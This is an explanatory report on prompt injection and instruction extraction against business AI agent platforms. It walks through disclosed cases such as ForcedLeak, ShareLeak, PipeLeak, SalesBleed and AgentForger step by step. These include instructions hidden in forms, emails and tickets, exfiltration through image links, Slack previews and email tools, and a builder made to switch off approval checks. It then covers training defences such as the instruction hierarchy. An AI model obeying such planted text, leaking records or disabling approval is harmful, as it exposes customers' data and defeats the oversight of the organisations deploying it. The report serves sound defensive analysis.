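One could object that this evidence mainly documents careless building. A competent developer wouldn't let a booking tool return any customer's card details, or put a password in text that a chatbot reads. Ynetnews reports a similar warning from Tenable that people without a development background may unknowingly grant excessive permissions.

Ogundoyin and colleagues conclude that a GPT's resistance to attacks depends on its maker's practices. They sent the same extraction request to eight of OpenAI's own models without customisation, and none disclosed its instructions. GPTs that resisted all their attacks also reported running on the same underlying models as GPTs that resisted none. This second finding is weaker evidence because it relies on the GPTs' own accounts of which model they run on, and about half of the resistant ones declined to answer.

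Better wording of the defensive instructions can help too. Wei and colleagues found that longer defences did better, especially those with examples of hostile requests and a fixed refusal. Wu and colleagues added defensive text to rebuilt versions of some of the GPTs they had extracted. The highest success rate of any attack on the instructions fell from 96.3% to zero, and disclosure of tool and file details fell from 100% to about 15%. But they reused their earlier attacks without adapting them to the new text. They present the wording as a proof of concept and leave its effect on ordinary use to later work.

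Many makers wrote a defence and still had their instructions leaked, which carelessness can't explain. Of the 2,157 GPTs with defensive statements in Wei and colleagues' sample, 77.5% were defeated by simple requests, and only 2.5% revealed nothing about their instructions under any of the attacks. About 52% of the leaking applications in Yang and colleagues' study also had defences. Yang and colleagues found that during the first part of the reply, the model's attention moved away from the defensive instruction and towards the attacker's request, which they call "attention drift". This suggests that a clear rule can lose its influence as the model starts to answer.

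Serpa and colleagues provide the cleanest evidence about models themselves, because they gave every model the same short system prompt. The prompt contained a random 16-character code and an explicit order never to reveal it. An AI agent steered by a researcher then tried to extract the code from 363 models. It succeeded with 296, usually with a single message. Another 17 were unusable for the test. The other 50, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, did not reveal the code.

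The choice of model therefore matters a great deal. Several recent models did well, but newer versions weren't always better. GPT-5 kept the code secret, while the later GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 disclosed it. Serpa and colleagues note that a model's success proves only that their attempts failed. They also didn't test tools or customer data, so the results don't measure how well these models would protect a booking system.

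Much of the disagreement comes from treating all the failures as the same kind. If Tenable's agent had followed every written rule perfectly, its tools would have stayed secret, and a sentence forbidding price changes would have protected the price. In those two cases, the maker's mistake was to rely on the model to follow a rule it couldn't follow consistently, so maker error and model weakness both contributed. Perfect obedience wouldn't have been enough to protect the card details, because the model also needed a reliable way to know which customer was asking, and the agent's design didn't give it one.

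## Instructions hidden in forms, emails and customer records

In indirect injection, an outsider can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in an email, web form or customer record that the agent later reads. Between February 2025 and June 2026, security researchers reported five such attacks on agents in Copilot Studio and Agentforce to Microsoft and Salesforce. In all five, the agent exfiltrated business data, meaning it sent the data out of the organisation to someone who should not have it. The researchers demonstrated the attacks in test set-ups, not on real customers.

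### The lethal trifecta

Such theft is possible when a system has access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to send data out. The software developer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". In a June 2025 post about a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, Willison (2025) wrote that any system with all three will have "the same exact security issue". By then he had seen versions of the attack in a dozen products.

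An agent without private data has nothing worth stealing. If it never reads untrusted text, an outsider can't give it instructions, and if it can't send data out, the attacker never receives what it collects. Even when all three conditions are present, theft isn't guaranteed, because the model still has to follow the injected instructions and the safeguards around it have to fail. Willison's sentence is better read as a prediction that attackers will eventually find wording that succeeds.

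An ordinary customer-service agent meets all three conditions. Suppose the furniture shop lets its agent answer complaints without an employee.

| Condition | What provides it | What the agent could not do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to private data | A tool that reads orders, names and addresses | Find the order that a customer is complaining about |
| Exposure to untrusted text | The public complaint form | Read complaints |
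| A way to send data out | A tool that sends email | Answer the customer |

The maker would have a good reason for each row, and might add them weeks apart without noticing that they complete a set.

The ways data can leave an agent are also harder to spot than the table suggests. When a chat window displays an image from the web, the browser requests it from a server, and the image's address can contain other information. Whoever runs the server can read that information in its log. Zenity dates the technique to June 2023, when the researcher Johann Rehberger used it to get data out of a Bing agent. An agent with no email tool may therefore still be able to send data out if its replies can include images.

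### An email to a customer-service inbox

Zenity's replica of the McKinsey agent met all three conditions from the start, and anyone could start a run by emailing its customer-service inbox.

An attacker who finds such an inbox doesn't know what data and tools the agent behind it can use, so Zenity Labs began by finding out. Its first email got the agent to reply to the sender with the name of its knowledge source. A second, almost identical email got back a list of the agent's tools, including those for sending email and reading Salesforce records. The agent had no conversation with anyone, and its maker had set it up to forward requests to colleagues, not to answer strangers. Tenable's researchers later got similar information from their AI travel agent by chatting with it.

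The researchers then used these names in two more emails. One made the agent send them the complete file that matches customers with account representatives. The file had only about ten rows, but Zenity Labs estimates that the agent could send about 100 at a time. The other email directed the agent to the Salesforce tool, and the agent replied with dozens of full customer records, as many as fitted in one message. Zenity describes this as exfiltrating the company's entire CRM (customer relationship management system), but the demonstration extracted only one email's worth of records from a test database. An attacker could presumably have obtained more by sending more emails.

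No employee clicked on anything or saw a warning. Security researchers call this a "zero-click" attack. No click was needed because the attacker's email started the run that stole the data.

Zenity reported the problem to Microsoft on February 21, 2025. Microsoft confirmed the behaviour on March 13 and issued a fix on April 24, and Zenity verified the next day that its emails no longer worked. Microsoft didn't explain what it had changed, but Zenity concluded from its own tests that the fix was mainly an injection classifier, a separate model that labels incoming text as a likely injection or as harmless. Zenity argues that such a filter can't cover every phrasing, tone and language, and warns that "prompt injection is still possible", but it gives no example of a new email that got past the fix.

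Zenity sells security products for agents and stands to gain from alarming results. *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) expresses an instinctive suspicion of security researchers' reports, because so many exaggerate, but still calls Zenity's report "sobering reading" for anyone planning to introduce such agents.

Zenity advises makers to specify exactly which addresses can trigger an agent. This would suit the finance agent, which could accept invoices only from known suppliers, but it would work less well for a customer-service inbox, because new customers write from unlisted addresses.

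### ForcedLeak: a sales form and an expired domain

Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature puts a form on a company's public website and saves each submission in the CRM as a "lead", a record of a possible customer. The security company Noma found that text entered in such a form could hijack an Agentforce agent. It named the flaw ForcedLeak and reported it to Salesforce on July 28, 2025. According to The Hacker News (2025), the flaw affected every organisation that used Agentforce with Web-to-Lead switched on.

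Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, sets out the attack in five steps:

1. The attacker submits the form with instructions in its description field.
2. An employee later asks the agent an ordinary question about the lead.
3. The agent reads the record and carries out both the employee's request and the attacker's instructions.
4. It searches the CRM for sensitive information about leads.
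5. It produces a reply that contains an image, and the request for the image carries the information to the attacker's server.

The attacker's text stayed in the Salesforce database until an employee asked an agent to look at the new lead. The employee was using the product as intended and had every reason to trust a record in the company's own CRM, whereas the attacker's text in the replica came in an email from a stranger.

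Salesforce's content security policy, which limits the sites from which a browser may load images, would normally have blocked the last step. But the policy still allowed a domain whose registration had expired. Noma's researchers registered that domain and used it to receive the leads' data.

ForcedLeak was partly an administrative slip. If Salesforce had renewed the expired domain, the image would not have loaded and the data would not have leaked. But the agent would still have followed the stranger's instructions, searched the CRM and written the reply.

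Willison (2025), in *ForcedLeak*, calls the flaw a "classic lethal trifecta" case and describes a two-part fix. Salesforce first corrected the list of approved image sources, then introduced Trusted URLs, a control that stops agents from producing links to domains the customer hasn't approved. According to Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*, Salesforce had put both measures in place and re-secured the expired domain by September 8, 2025. Noma's findings became public on September 25.

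Both parts of the fix concern where output can go. Salesforce told Hackread that the patches prevent agents from sending output to untrusted addresses, and it called the security of prompt injection "a complex and evolving area". It also advised customers to search their existing leads for unusual submissions, since a planted instruction could still be in the database.

EchoLeak, the flaw that Willison wrote about in June 2025, let an email make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. Gruss, of the company that discovered it, told Fortune (2025) that the same basic problem could affect platforms such as Agentforce, and hoped that other vendors "will wake up". Noma reported ForcedLeak, a case like the one Gruss had warned about, less than seven weeks after the Fortune article appeared.

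### ShareLeak and PipeLeak: two forms, two email tools

On April 15, 2026, the security company Capsule published one attack on each platform. Both started with a form and ended with an email.

ShareLeak affected Copilot Studio agents that process SharePoint forms. The attacker typed instructions into an ordinary field, such as the comments field. VentureBeat's *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway* (2026) reports that, in Capsule's testing, Copilot Studio joined the comment to the agent's system instructions without filtering it. The comment imitated a system message, and the agent treated it as one. The agent then looked up customer data in connected SharePoint lists and emailed it to an outside address through Outlook. According to CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026), the data included names,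 addresses and phone numbers.

Many organisations use data loss prevention software to detect confidential information being sent out. It didn't react here because an approved program sent the email through a legitimate Outlook action. The system treated that action as authorised, so there was no sign of a break-in to detect.

Capsule discovered the flaw on November 24, 2025. Microsoft took eleven days to confirm it and released a patch on January 15, 2026. Microsoft's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the official record from January 22, describes only the outcome, that an attacker could view sensitive information without a login. Copilot Studio runs on Microsoft's servers, so customers had nothing to install. Neither the record nor the press coverage explains what Microsoft changed. The patch may have separated comments from system instructions, blocked Capsule's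 wording, or restricted the email.

PipeLeak affected Agentforce and again started with a public lead form. In Capsule's demonstration, an employee asked the agent to review a lead. The agent followed the instructions in it, retrieved other leads and emailed them out, and the employee saw no sign of this. Capsule's chief executive, Naor Paz, told VentureBeat that the tests never reached a limit and that the agent would "just continue to leak all the CRM".

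Salesforce's fix for ForcedLeak, Trusted URLs, didn't help because it checks web addresses in the agent's output. The agent could send data out by email, using a tool the customer had deliberately given it, without including a suspicious link or image.

Salesforce acknowledged the injection to Capsule but called the way data got out "configuration-specific". Customers could already switch on a setting that makes a person approve the agent's actions. Capsule objected that requiring approval defeats the purpose of an autonomous agent, leaving what Paz called "just a human clicking through the agent's actions". The objection is fair for hundreds of routine emails, but less convincing for the rare one that would send a batch of customer records to an unknown address.

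The same week, Salesforce changed the default. Claw Times, citing VentureBeat, reports that Salesforce had "remediated the specific scenario described" and that agents would now ask for confirmation before email actions unless someone turns this off. Having confirmation on by default matters a lot on a no-code platform, because a maker with no security training may never look for the setting.

Capsule also had something to gain from the publicity. It launched publicly and announced $7 million in funding on the day of the disclosure, and it sells a product that checks agents' tool requests before they run. But Microsoft confirmed ShareLeak, and Salesforce acknowledged the injection behind PipeLeak.

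### Did Microsoft's patch fail?

Some accounts of ShareLeak claim that data continued to leak after Microsoft's patch. Claw Times says the patch "didn't hold". The OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks*, an AI-generated entry in its AI incident database, states that data leaked despite "patches and safety mechanisms" and that someone exploited the flaws in practice.

The reporters who dealt with Capsule directly give a different sequence of events. According to VentureBeat, Microsoft's safety mechanisms flagged the request as suspicious "during Capsule's testing", but the agent sent the data anyway. CSO Online, which saw Capsule's disclosures before publication, also reports that data left even when the safety mechanisms flagged suspicious behaviour, and that Microsoft patched the issue after Capsule's disclosure. In the reported test, the safety mechanism failed before the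 patch existed. Neither outlet describes a successful attack on the patched version.

VentureBeat's headline probably caused some of the confusion, because it mentions the patch before the data that left "anyway". PipeLeak may have added to it, because an earlier patch did leave a route open in that case, but that patch was Salesforce's fix for ForcedLeak. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* reports that both companies have addressed their flaws.

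The claim about exploitation in practice is also doubtful. In an assessment added to the official record on January 24, 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed known exploitation of ShareLeak as "none". The data that leaked was test data taken by Capsule's researchers.

Even in the corrected account, the safeguard flagged the request as suspicious but still let the agent complete it. The public reports don't explain why. The warning may only have been logged, or it may have come too late to stop the email.

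### SalesBleed: past the link control

In September 2026, a year after ForcedLeak, Zenity published another set of attacks on Agentforce, which it named SalesBleed. As in ForcedLeak, the attacker planted text through the public Web-to-Lead form, and the text stayed in the CRM until an employee asked the agent to process the lead.

Antipov (2026), in *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM*, reports that researchers got around the Trusted URLs control because it misread certain web addresses and let them through. The agent then put CRM data into the address of an image, and the employee's browser sent the data to the researchers' server when it loaded the image, without requiring a click.

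The agent had been looking at a lead, but it could also read Accounts, the table of existing customers. 三村 (2026) notes in *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性* that the standard agent for CRM work had this access in Zenity's test environment. The researchers took company names, deal sizes and email addresses, fields they chose only for the demonstration. Zenity, quoted by Poireault (2026) in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, explains that the injection could have requested anything the agent's tool for querying records could reach.

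Antipov adds that Agentforce could display a notice that security policy had blocked the content, even though the request containing the data had already gone out. An employee who read that notice would reasonably conclude that the protection had worked and would have no reason to report anything. The planted lead also stayed in the table, so the next question about it could trigger the instructions again.

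Two more problems involved Slack, a workplace chat service that companies can connect to Agentforce. Slack automatically fetches linked pages to show a preview. If the agent posted a link that contained CRM data, Slack's request for the preview sent the data to the attacker, again without a click.

The other Slack problem was phishing rather than data theft. One of the agent's standard actions let it reply in a Slack thread without asking for confirmation or clearly showing who had started the action. A stranger who filled in a web form could therefore make the company's agent post a phishing message, such as one that tricks people into giving away a password. Employees who have learned to distrust outside emails have little reason to doubt an internal assistant in a work channel.

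This attack needs only two of Willison's three conditions. The agent must read untrusted text and be able to post messages, but it doesn't have to read private data. Setting the price of a trip to zero in Tenable's test would not have required stealing data either. The trifecta is a good guide to data theft, but a maker who used it as a complete checklist would miss hijacks that change a record or deceive a colleague.

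Zenity reported the problems on June 1, 2026, and the fixes came in stages. Poireault dates the fix for the Trusted URLs bypass to August 18, and 三村 and Antipov report that it had been confirmed by August 19. By August 20, Slack messages correctly showed who had initiated them. The last change, confirmed on September 21, requires a user's approval for risky Slack actions by default. Zenity published its findings three days later. According to 三村, public sources contain no evidence that anyone exploited SalesBleed before then.

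### Why the same kind of entry kept working

The five attacks differ more in how the data left than in how the instructions got in.

| Attack | Entry | Way out | What the vendor closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zenity's replica, fixed April 2025 | Email to an open inbox | The agent's email tool | Zenity's wording, apparently with a classifier |
| ForcedLeak, fixed September 2025 | Public lead form | Image from an expired trusted domain | That domain, and links to unapproved domains |
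| ShareLeak, fixed January 2026 | SharePoint form | The agent's Outlook tool | Not public |
| PipeLeak, fixed April 2026 | Public lead form | The agent's email tool | Emails without human approval, by default |
| SalesBleed, fixed August to September 2026 | Public lead form | Images and Slack previews | The bypass of the link control, and Slack actions without approval, by default |

The pattern is especially clear on Agentforce. After Salesforce blocked untrusted links, Capsule's attack sent data out by email. After Salesforce made approval of emails the default, Zenity's attack sent data out through addresses that the link control had misread. In all three cases, an instruction in a lead form could steer the agent. The pattern is less certain on Copilot Studio because Microsoft explained neither of its fixes. However, ShareLeak shows that months after the first fix, untrusted text in a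 form, rather than an email, could still hijack an agent.

Salesforce's choice was understandable. Software can check a web address against a list, and persuasive writing can't change the result. Text in the lead form can't be checked this way, because the agent has to read whatever customers write. A vendor that needs a fix within weeks will naturally look for one outside the model.

Exfiltration is hard to prevent because someone has to think of every way data could leave. In May 2026 Willison wrote about Copilot Cowork, another Microsoft agent product, which could send email without approval if it went to the user's own inbox. The email could include images from outside websites, so data could leave when the user opened the message. Willison (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, considers preventing exfiltration the biggest challenge in designing such systems.

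Zenity likewise says that any vendor's agent "has the same three ingredients sitting in the same place" if it reads records from outsiders, displays links or images, and has tools that reach sensitive data. Zenity's list is more specific than Willison's because it names links and images as the way data gets out, but PipeLeak and the replica needed neither.

In each of these five cases, the model followed instructions it should have treated as data, and together the cases show that the problem persisted from early 2025 to the middle of 2026. They are weaker evidence of how susceptible the models are, because none of them provides an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wants. Researchers publish the wording that worked and seldom count the drafts that failed, so the same five reports could have come from testing a model that resisted 99 attempts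 out of 100.

We can't tell from these cases whether the models improved over those months, because the published accounts don't compare models on the same task and the set-ups differ in their instructions, tools and data. SalesBleed might have taken far more effort than ForcedLeak, or about the same.

The fixes stopped the attacks that the researchers had reported. Those that a vendor or researcher described were filters on incoming text, restrictions on links, or requests for human approval. If another sales lead contains an instruction that none of these measures covers, the outcome still depends on whether the model recognises it as text from a stranger.

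## Hijacked agents that call other agents, run code or create new agents

In the attacks on Copilot Studio and Agentforce, each hijacked agent did the damage with its own tools. Some platforms also let agents pass work to each other, write and run programs, or build new agents. With these features, an attacker can do more than the hijacked agent's own tools allow.

### How Now Assist agents find each other

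Many companies run their internal help desks on ServiceNow's software, which stores each employee's request as a record called a ticket. ServiceNow's Now Assist adds AI agents that can read and change such records. In November 2025 the security company AppOmni published a test in which an ordinary user's ticket led an administrator's agents to copy a record that the user wasn't allowed to see.

The test relied on "agent discovery", which lets agents share a task even if nobody has placed them in the same workflow. Two components handle this in the background. The ReAct engine controls the flow of information between agents and delegates tasks to them, and the orchestrator searches for the most suitable agent when the engine needs one. According to AppOmni, most users and even platform administrators don't realise that these components exist.

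Three settings determine whether agents can find each other, and all three allowed it by default:

- The language model has to support discovery. Customers could choose ServiceNow's own model or one from Azure OpenAI, and both supported it.
- The agents have to be on the same team. Now Assist automatically groups agents into one team when makers deploy them to the same chat assistant.
- The agents have to be "discoverable". The platform marks them this way when makers publish them.

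A maker can therefore connect two agents just by publishing them to the same place. Suppose a team has *n* discoverable agents, and *T*ᵢ is the set of tools belonging to agent *i*. An injection that reaches any one of them can potentially use

*T*₁ ∪ *T*₂ ∪ … ∪ *T*ₙ

which is every tool on the team. A security review that examined the agents one at a time could miss this, because an agent that only summarises tickets looks harmless.

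### The ticket and the restricted record

Aaron Costello, who led the research at AppOmni, used two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents. One read and summarised tickets. The other could read, create and update many kinds of records, including tickets. Costello put both in a chat channel that only an administrator could use.

The test then went as follows:

1. Costello created a user who could file tickets but couldn't read anyone else's. As this user, Costello filed a ticket with instructions in its description field.
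2. The administrator started a run in which the first agent read that ticket.
3. The instructions called for changes to records, so the platform brought in the second agent.
4. The agents read a restricted ticket and copied its contents into the user's own ticket.
5. The user could now open that ticket and read the restricted contents.

The data moved within ServiceNow, from a record the user couldn't open to one the user could, so checks on outgoing links or emails, like those Salesforce added to Agentforce, would not have caught it. In other tests, Costello got an agent to give a user the administrator role. Where the system could send email, Costello could also have the contents of records emailed to an outside address.

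ServiceNow's own prompt injection protection was on throughout the test. AppOmni doesn't explain why the protection failed to stop the attack or report how many attempts the test took, so the result shows that the protection can miss this kind of injection, but not how often. AppOmni sells a product that monitors ServiceNow agents and advertises it in the article.

### Why the agents had the administrator's rights

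Unless a customer configures them differently, Now Assist agents act with the rights of the user who started the interaction. This rule is sensible for ordinary requests because it stops employees from using a powerful agent to open confidential records they can't open themselves.

Tenable's travel agent had no such check and gave out other customers' card details. ServiceNow did have one, and it worked when the low-privileged user tried to open the restricted ticket directly. In simplified form, the check was:

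read(*record*, *u*) → the contents, but only if *u* may see them

During the attack, *u* was the administrator, who had started the run and was allowed to see everything involved. The check didn't include the user who had written the instructions. This is the "confused deputy" problem that David C describes, with the administrator's agents as the deputy.

Adding a second agent didn't change *u*. The record-management agent received its task from another agent, but within a run that the administrator had started, so it also inherited the administrator's rights. Neither agent had more access than it was meant to have under the rule. The attacker gained access by getting someone with more rights to start the run.

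Other platforms have different rules. In Copilot Studio, an event trigger uses the maker's login rights. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026), an agent running in ChatGPT can use the app connections of the person running it. In Slack, the agent generally uses connections that belong to it or that its builder configured, because Slack can't pause a run for each person to log in.

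| Platform and setting | Whose access the agent uses |
|---|---|
| Copilot Studio, event trigger | The maker's |
| Now Assist, by default | That of the user who started the interaction |
| Workspace Agents, in ChatGPT | That of the person running the agent, where the app supports it |
| Workspace Agents, in Slack | Usually a shared connection or one the builder configured |

None of these rules depends on who wrote the text that the agent reads. A stricter rule could limit each run to records that everyone who wrote part of its context is allowed to see. This would have blocked the copying in AppOmni's test, but it would also prevent useful work, such as an administrator's agent comparing an employee's ticket with a restricted report about the same fault.

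### What the settings can fix

The Hacker News quotes Costello as saying the discovery "isn't a bug in the AI" but expected behaviour under certain default settings. ServiceNow agreed that the system was working as intended and updated its documentation to explain the risks more clearly.

The settings explain how a ticket summary could lead to a change in another record, but not the first step, in which a model followed instructions in a ticket it was only supposed to read. If the customer had put the two agents on separate teams, the ticket could still have distorted the summary, but it couldn't have reached the second agent's tools.

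AppOmni recommends four measures:

- Run powerful tools, such as those that change records or send email, in supervised mode, so that a person reviews each action first. AppOmni says these attacks succeed only when tools run without such review.
- Leave the platform's autonomous override off. When it is on, an agent with even one autonomous tool runs all its tools autonomously, including those that the maker set to supervised. ServiceNow leaves it off by default.
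- Put agents with different duties on separate teams, so that one that reads strangers' text can't call on one that edits records.
- Monitor what agents do, and look for tool requests that don't fit the original task.

Separate teams are the most useful of these measures for limiting discovery, because they reduce the tools an injection can reach and don't depend on anyone spotting a suspicious action. AppOmni acknowledges that some risk remains, since a hijacked agent can still use anything available to its own team. Customers also lose some of the convenience of discovery, which lets an agent get help with a task its maker didn't foresee.

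### Agents that write and run code

Flowise is a tool for building language model applications by dragging components onto a screen and connecting them. One component, the CSV Agent, answers questions about a CSV file, which stores a table as plain text. If someone asks which region had the highest sales, for example, the model writes a short Python program, and Flowise runs it.

With a fixed tool such as the furniture shop's refund tool, a hijacked model can choose the wrong customer or amount, but it can only issue refunds. If the model can write and run a program, it can do anything the program has permission to do on the computer where it runs.

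NVD's *CVE-2026-70477 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a flaw in Flowise. A prompt injection sent to an application with a CSV Agent could make the model write malicious code. Flowise checked the code before running it, but the check could miss harmful code, which then ran without a sandbox. An attacker could therefore run any code they chose with the rights of the service account the software runs under.

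Zero Day Initiative, which reported the flaw to Flowise, says in its advisory *Flowise CSV Agent Prompt Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) that the attacker didn't need a login. In the official record, GitHub scored the flaw's severity at 9.5 out of 10 because it could seriously harm both the Flowise server and systems connected to it. GitHub also rated the attack as complex, so it isn't necessarily easy to carry out.

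Version 3.1.3 fixes the flaw. Organisations that run their own copy of Flowise have to install it, whereas Microsoft could patch ShareLeak on its own servers.

Dre Cura of TrendAI Research discovered the flaw, and Zero Day Initiative reported it to Flowise on April 23, 2026. Eight weeks earlier, Zero Day Initiative had reported another flaw in the same component, found by Cura and Nicholas Zubrisky. Zero Day Initiative's *FlowiseAI Flowise CSV Agent Prompt Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) describes the earlier flaw in the same words but links to a different update. The advisories don't give a date for the first update, so the later flaw may have been a way to bypass that update or a second, existing weakness.

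The official record classifies CVE-2026-70477 as code injection, a type of flaw in which outside input becomes part of a program. SQL injection works similarly, but its remedy, the parameterised query, needs a command written in advance. That remedy doesn't suit the CSV Agent, which writes a new program for each question. A sandbox couldn't have prevented the model from being misled, but it would have limited the damage.

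A third flaw in the same component is an ordinary software fault. According to Zero Day Initiative's *Flowise CSV_Agent customReadCSV Code Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026), Flowise uses text from a logged-in user to run Python code without properly checking the text. The advisory doesn't mention prompt injection or any need to mislead a model.

### A link that built an agent

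OpenAI's Workspace Agents can work with apps such as Outlook, Gmail, Slack and Google Drive, and run on a schedule. People create them by talking to a builder, an AI system that turns a description into a working agent. Normally, they choose a template, describe the task, connect apps, decide which actions need approval, test the agent and publish it.

Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (July 23, 2026) describes a flaw that Zenity named AgentForger. An employee who clicked an outside attacker's link would unknowingly create an agent that had access to the employee's accounts and took orders from the attacker.

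The flaw extended cross-site request forgery, a familiar web attack. Someone who is logged in to a website clicks a malicious link, which makes their browser send the site a request they didn't intend. The site accepts it because the person is logged in. The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent* points out that such an attack normally triggers a single unwanted action, whereas AgentForger created a whole agent.

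The link led to the genuine ChatGPT website and contained instructions for the builder. The page submitted them automatically, as if the employee had typed them and pressed Enter. In a demonstration by Zenity Labs, the builder then did the following without further input:

- It created an agent and attached apps that the employee had already connected to ChatGPT.
- It turned off the approval requirement for actions in Outlook.
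- It published the agent and scheduled it to run every five minutes.
- It ran the agent in preview mode, which acted on the employee's real accounts.

The attack worked only on someone who was logged in, had access to Workspace Agents and had connected at least one app. Because the connection already existed, ChatGPT didn't show a new permission screen that might have alerted the employee. According to OpenAI's security overview, administrators can control who may build agents, so companies that let only a few people do so would have had fewer employees at risk.

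According to the overview, actions that change data also require human approval by default, but builders can configure this. The default was sound, but the builder could change it in response to text in the same conversation. Salesforce made approval the default for emails after PipeLeak, and this kind of protection works only if an attacker can't get the system to switch it off.

### What the forged agent could do

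Once the agent was running, the attacker could email it new tasks, and it would email back the results. The employee didn't have to click anything else or keep ChatGPT open. This agent checked for tasks on a schedule, while the hijacked agents in the earlier cases acted when an email arrived or an employee asked a question.

Zenity Labs tested the agent with a series of tasks. The agent compiled a map of the organisation, including people's roles, current projects and regular meetings. It searched email and shared files and found a board presentation about planned job cuts and a list of employees with their pay. It also found a password in a Slack message and emailed it to the attacker.

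The agent could also act under the employee's name. In one test, it sent colleagues a Teams message with a link to a fake login page. Other tests included an internal request to approve a $242,500 transfer. Zenity reports that such internal phishing could create more compromised agents.

The attack happened at the builder, which followed the attacker's instructions instead of the employee's. As a result, the attacker effectively wrote the agent's system prompt, and stealing data was the agent's assigned task. The agent itself wasn't hijacked in the usual sense, so a safeguard that looks for actions that conflict with an agent's instructions would not have flagged the theft.

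Even a builder that could perfectly separate instructions from data might have made the same mistake, because the platform submitted the attacker's text as the employee's own message, which the builder was supposed to follow. A model can't give text the right authority if the platform mislabels the author. Event triggers in Copilot Studio have a milder version of this problem, where a supplier's email arrives as a message to the agent.

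A forged agent should have left traces in the logs that OpenAI offers business and education customers, which record new agents, changes to schedules and requests to connected apps. An administrator would still have had to notice an unfamiliar agent among the legitimate ones. Zenity's co-founder Michael Bargury says existing security controls "were never built to see" this kind of failure, and that may be true of many standard tools.

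### OpenAI's fix

Zenity reported AgentForger to OpenAI on June 4, 2026, and OpenAI responded within a day. By June 8 it had removed the link feature that carried instructions to the builder, The Decoder reports. Attackers could no longer start the process this way.

Zenity Labs said the flaw also arose because the builder could change approval settings in response to text. The published accounts of the fix mention only the link feature, so it is unclear whether OpenAI also restricted what the builder can change. If it did not, someone who found another way to send the builder instructions might still be able to change those settings.

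TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* reports that there is no evidence that attackers found or used the flaw before the fix. The article doesn't attribute this claim to OpenAI, and none of the published accounts quotes the company about whether anyone abused the flaw.

### A Google flaw that didn't require misleading a model

Two weeks before Zenity's announcement, Varonis' *Rogue Agent* (2026) described a flaw with similar consequences in Google's Dialogflow CX, a platform for building customer service chatbots. The flaw let an attacker read customers' conversations and make a chatbot send messages of the attacker's choice, such as a request to re-enter a password. The attack could also spread from one chatbot to others in the same Google Cloud project.

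Dialogflow lets developers add their own Python code to an agent. Google ran this code in one environment shared by all the agents in a project, without properly isolating the agents from each other. Someone with permission to edit one agent could therefore interfere with every other agent in the project that used custom code.

The Hacker News (2026) notes that the attacker needed editing rights and that the flaw "did not touch the model at all", so the attack did not rely on prompt injection. The realistic threat is therefore a malicious employee or a stolen developer account. The Now Assist attack, in contrast, needed only a user who could file a ticket.

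A useful distinction between the two kinds of flaw is whether the attack depends on a model acting on an outsider's text. This is less clear-cut for AgentForger than for the others.

| Flaw | Did a model have to act on an outsider's text? | What removes the flaw or limits the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Now Assist ticket | Yes, text in a record | Separate teams and human review |
| Flowise, CVE-2026-70477 | Yes, text sent to the application | Version 3.1.3 |
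| AgentForger | Yes, but the platform presented it as the employee's own message | Removal of the link feature |
| Flowise, August 2026 advisory | No, as far as the advisory describes | A software update |
| Dialogflow CX | No | Google's repair of the shared environment |

Google issued a first fix in April 2026 and completed the repair in June, about seven months after Varonis reported the problem. A Google Cloud spokesperson told Axios that the company had "fully mitigated" the underlying issue, that it knew of no compromised customers and that customers did not need to do anything. A vendor can more confidently claim to have fully fixed a flaw in how it isolates programs than to have made a model respond safely to every possible ticket.

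A customer who receives a request for a password can't tell which kind of flaw caused it, but where investigators need to look depends on the flaw. Varonis and Google recommend checking for suspicious changes to agents, and Varonis also suggests looking for unusual users, addresses and access times. After ForcedLeak, Salesforce told customers to search their sales leads, because the attacker had put the instructions there and hadn't changed the agent.

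## How far training has made models resist injection

In most attacks on these platforms, a model acted on text from a stranger. Developers now train models to ignore such text, and on some published tests the best models do so more than 99% of the time. Early agents did much worse. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 1,054 cases in which attacks on an agent running GPT-4 succeeded roughly one time in four. The improvement is large, though the tests differ too much to measure it exactly.

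### The instruction hierarchy

In 2024 Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI published *The Instruction Hierarchy*, which described a way to train models to prioritize instructions by source. The system prompt ranks first, the user's messages second and tool results last. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher-ranked one.

The training examples include both compatible and conflicting instructions. If a customer asks the furniture shop's agent to answer in Spanish, the request fits the maker's purpose, so training rewards the model for following it. If a complaint form contains an instruction to issue a refund, training rewards the response the model would have given without that instruction. When an employee has asked for a summary of the form, the model is rewarded for writing the summary without issuing a refund.

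Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo this way. It became more resistant, even to kinds of attack they had left out of the training data, but it also refused some harmless requests.

The ranking also depends on the platform labelling each text correctly, which ChatGPT failed to do in the AgentForger attack.

### What the training rewards

Developers later added adversarial training. They collect or generate attacks that work on the current model, pair each with the response they want, train on the pairs, and then repeat with new attacks.

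SecAlign, the training defence that Shilov and colleagues compared with their attention gates, is a published example. It uses direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. For a context that contains an injection, let *g* be a response that does the user's task and *b* a response that obeys the injection. The training process adjusts the model to reduce

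loss = −log σ( *β* × [ log( *π*(*g*) / *π*₀(*g*) ) − log( *π*(*b*) / *π*₀(*b*) ) ] )

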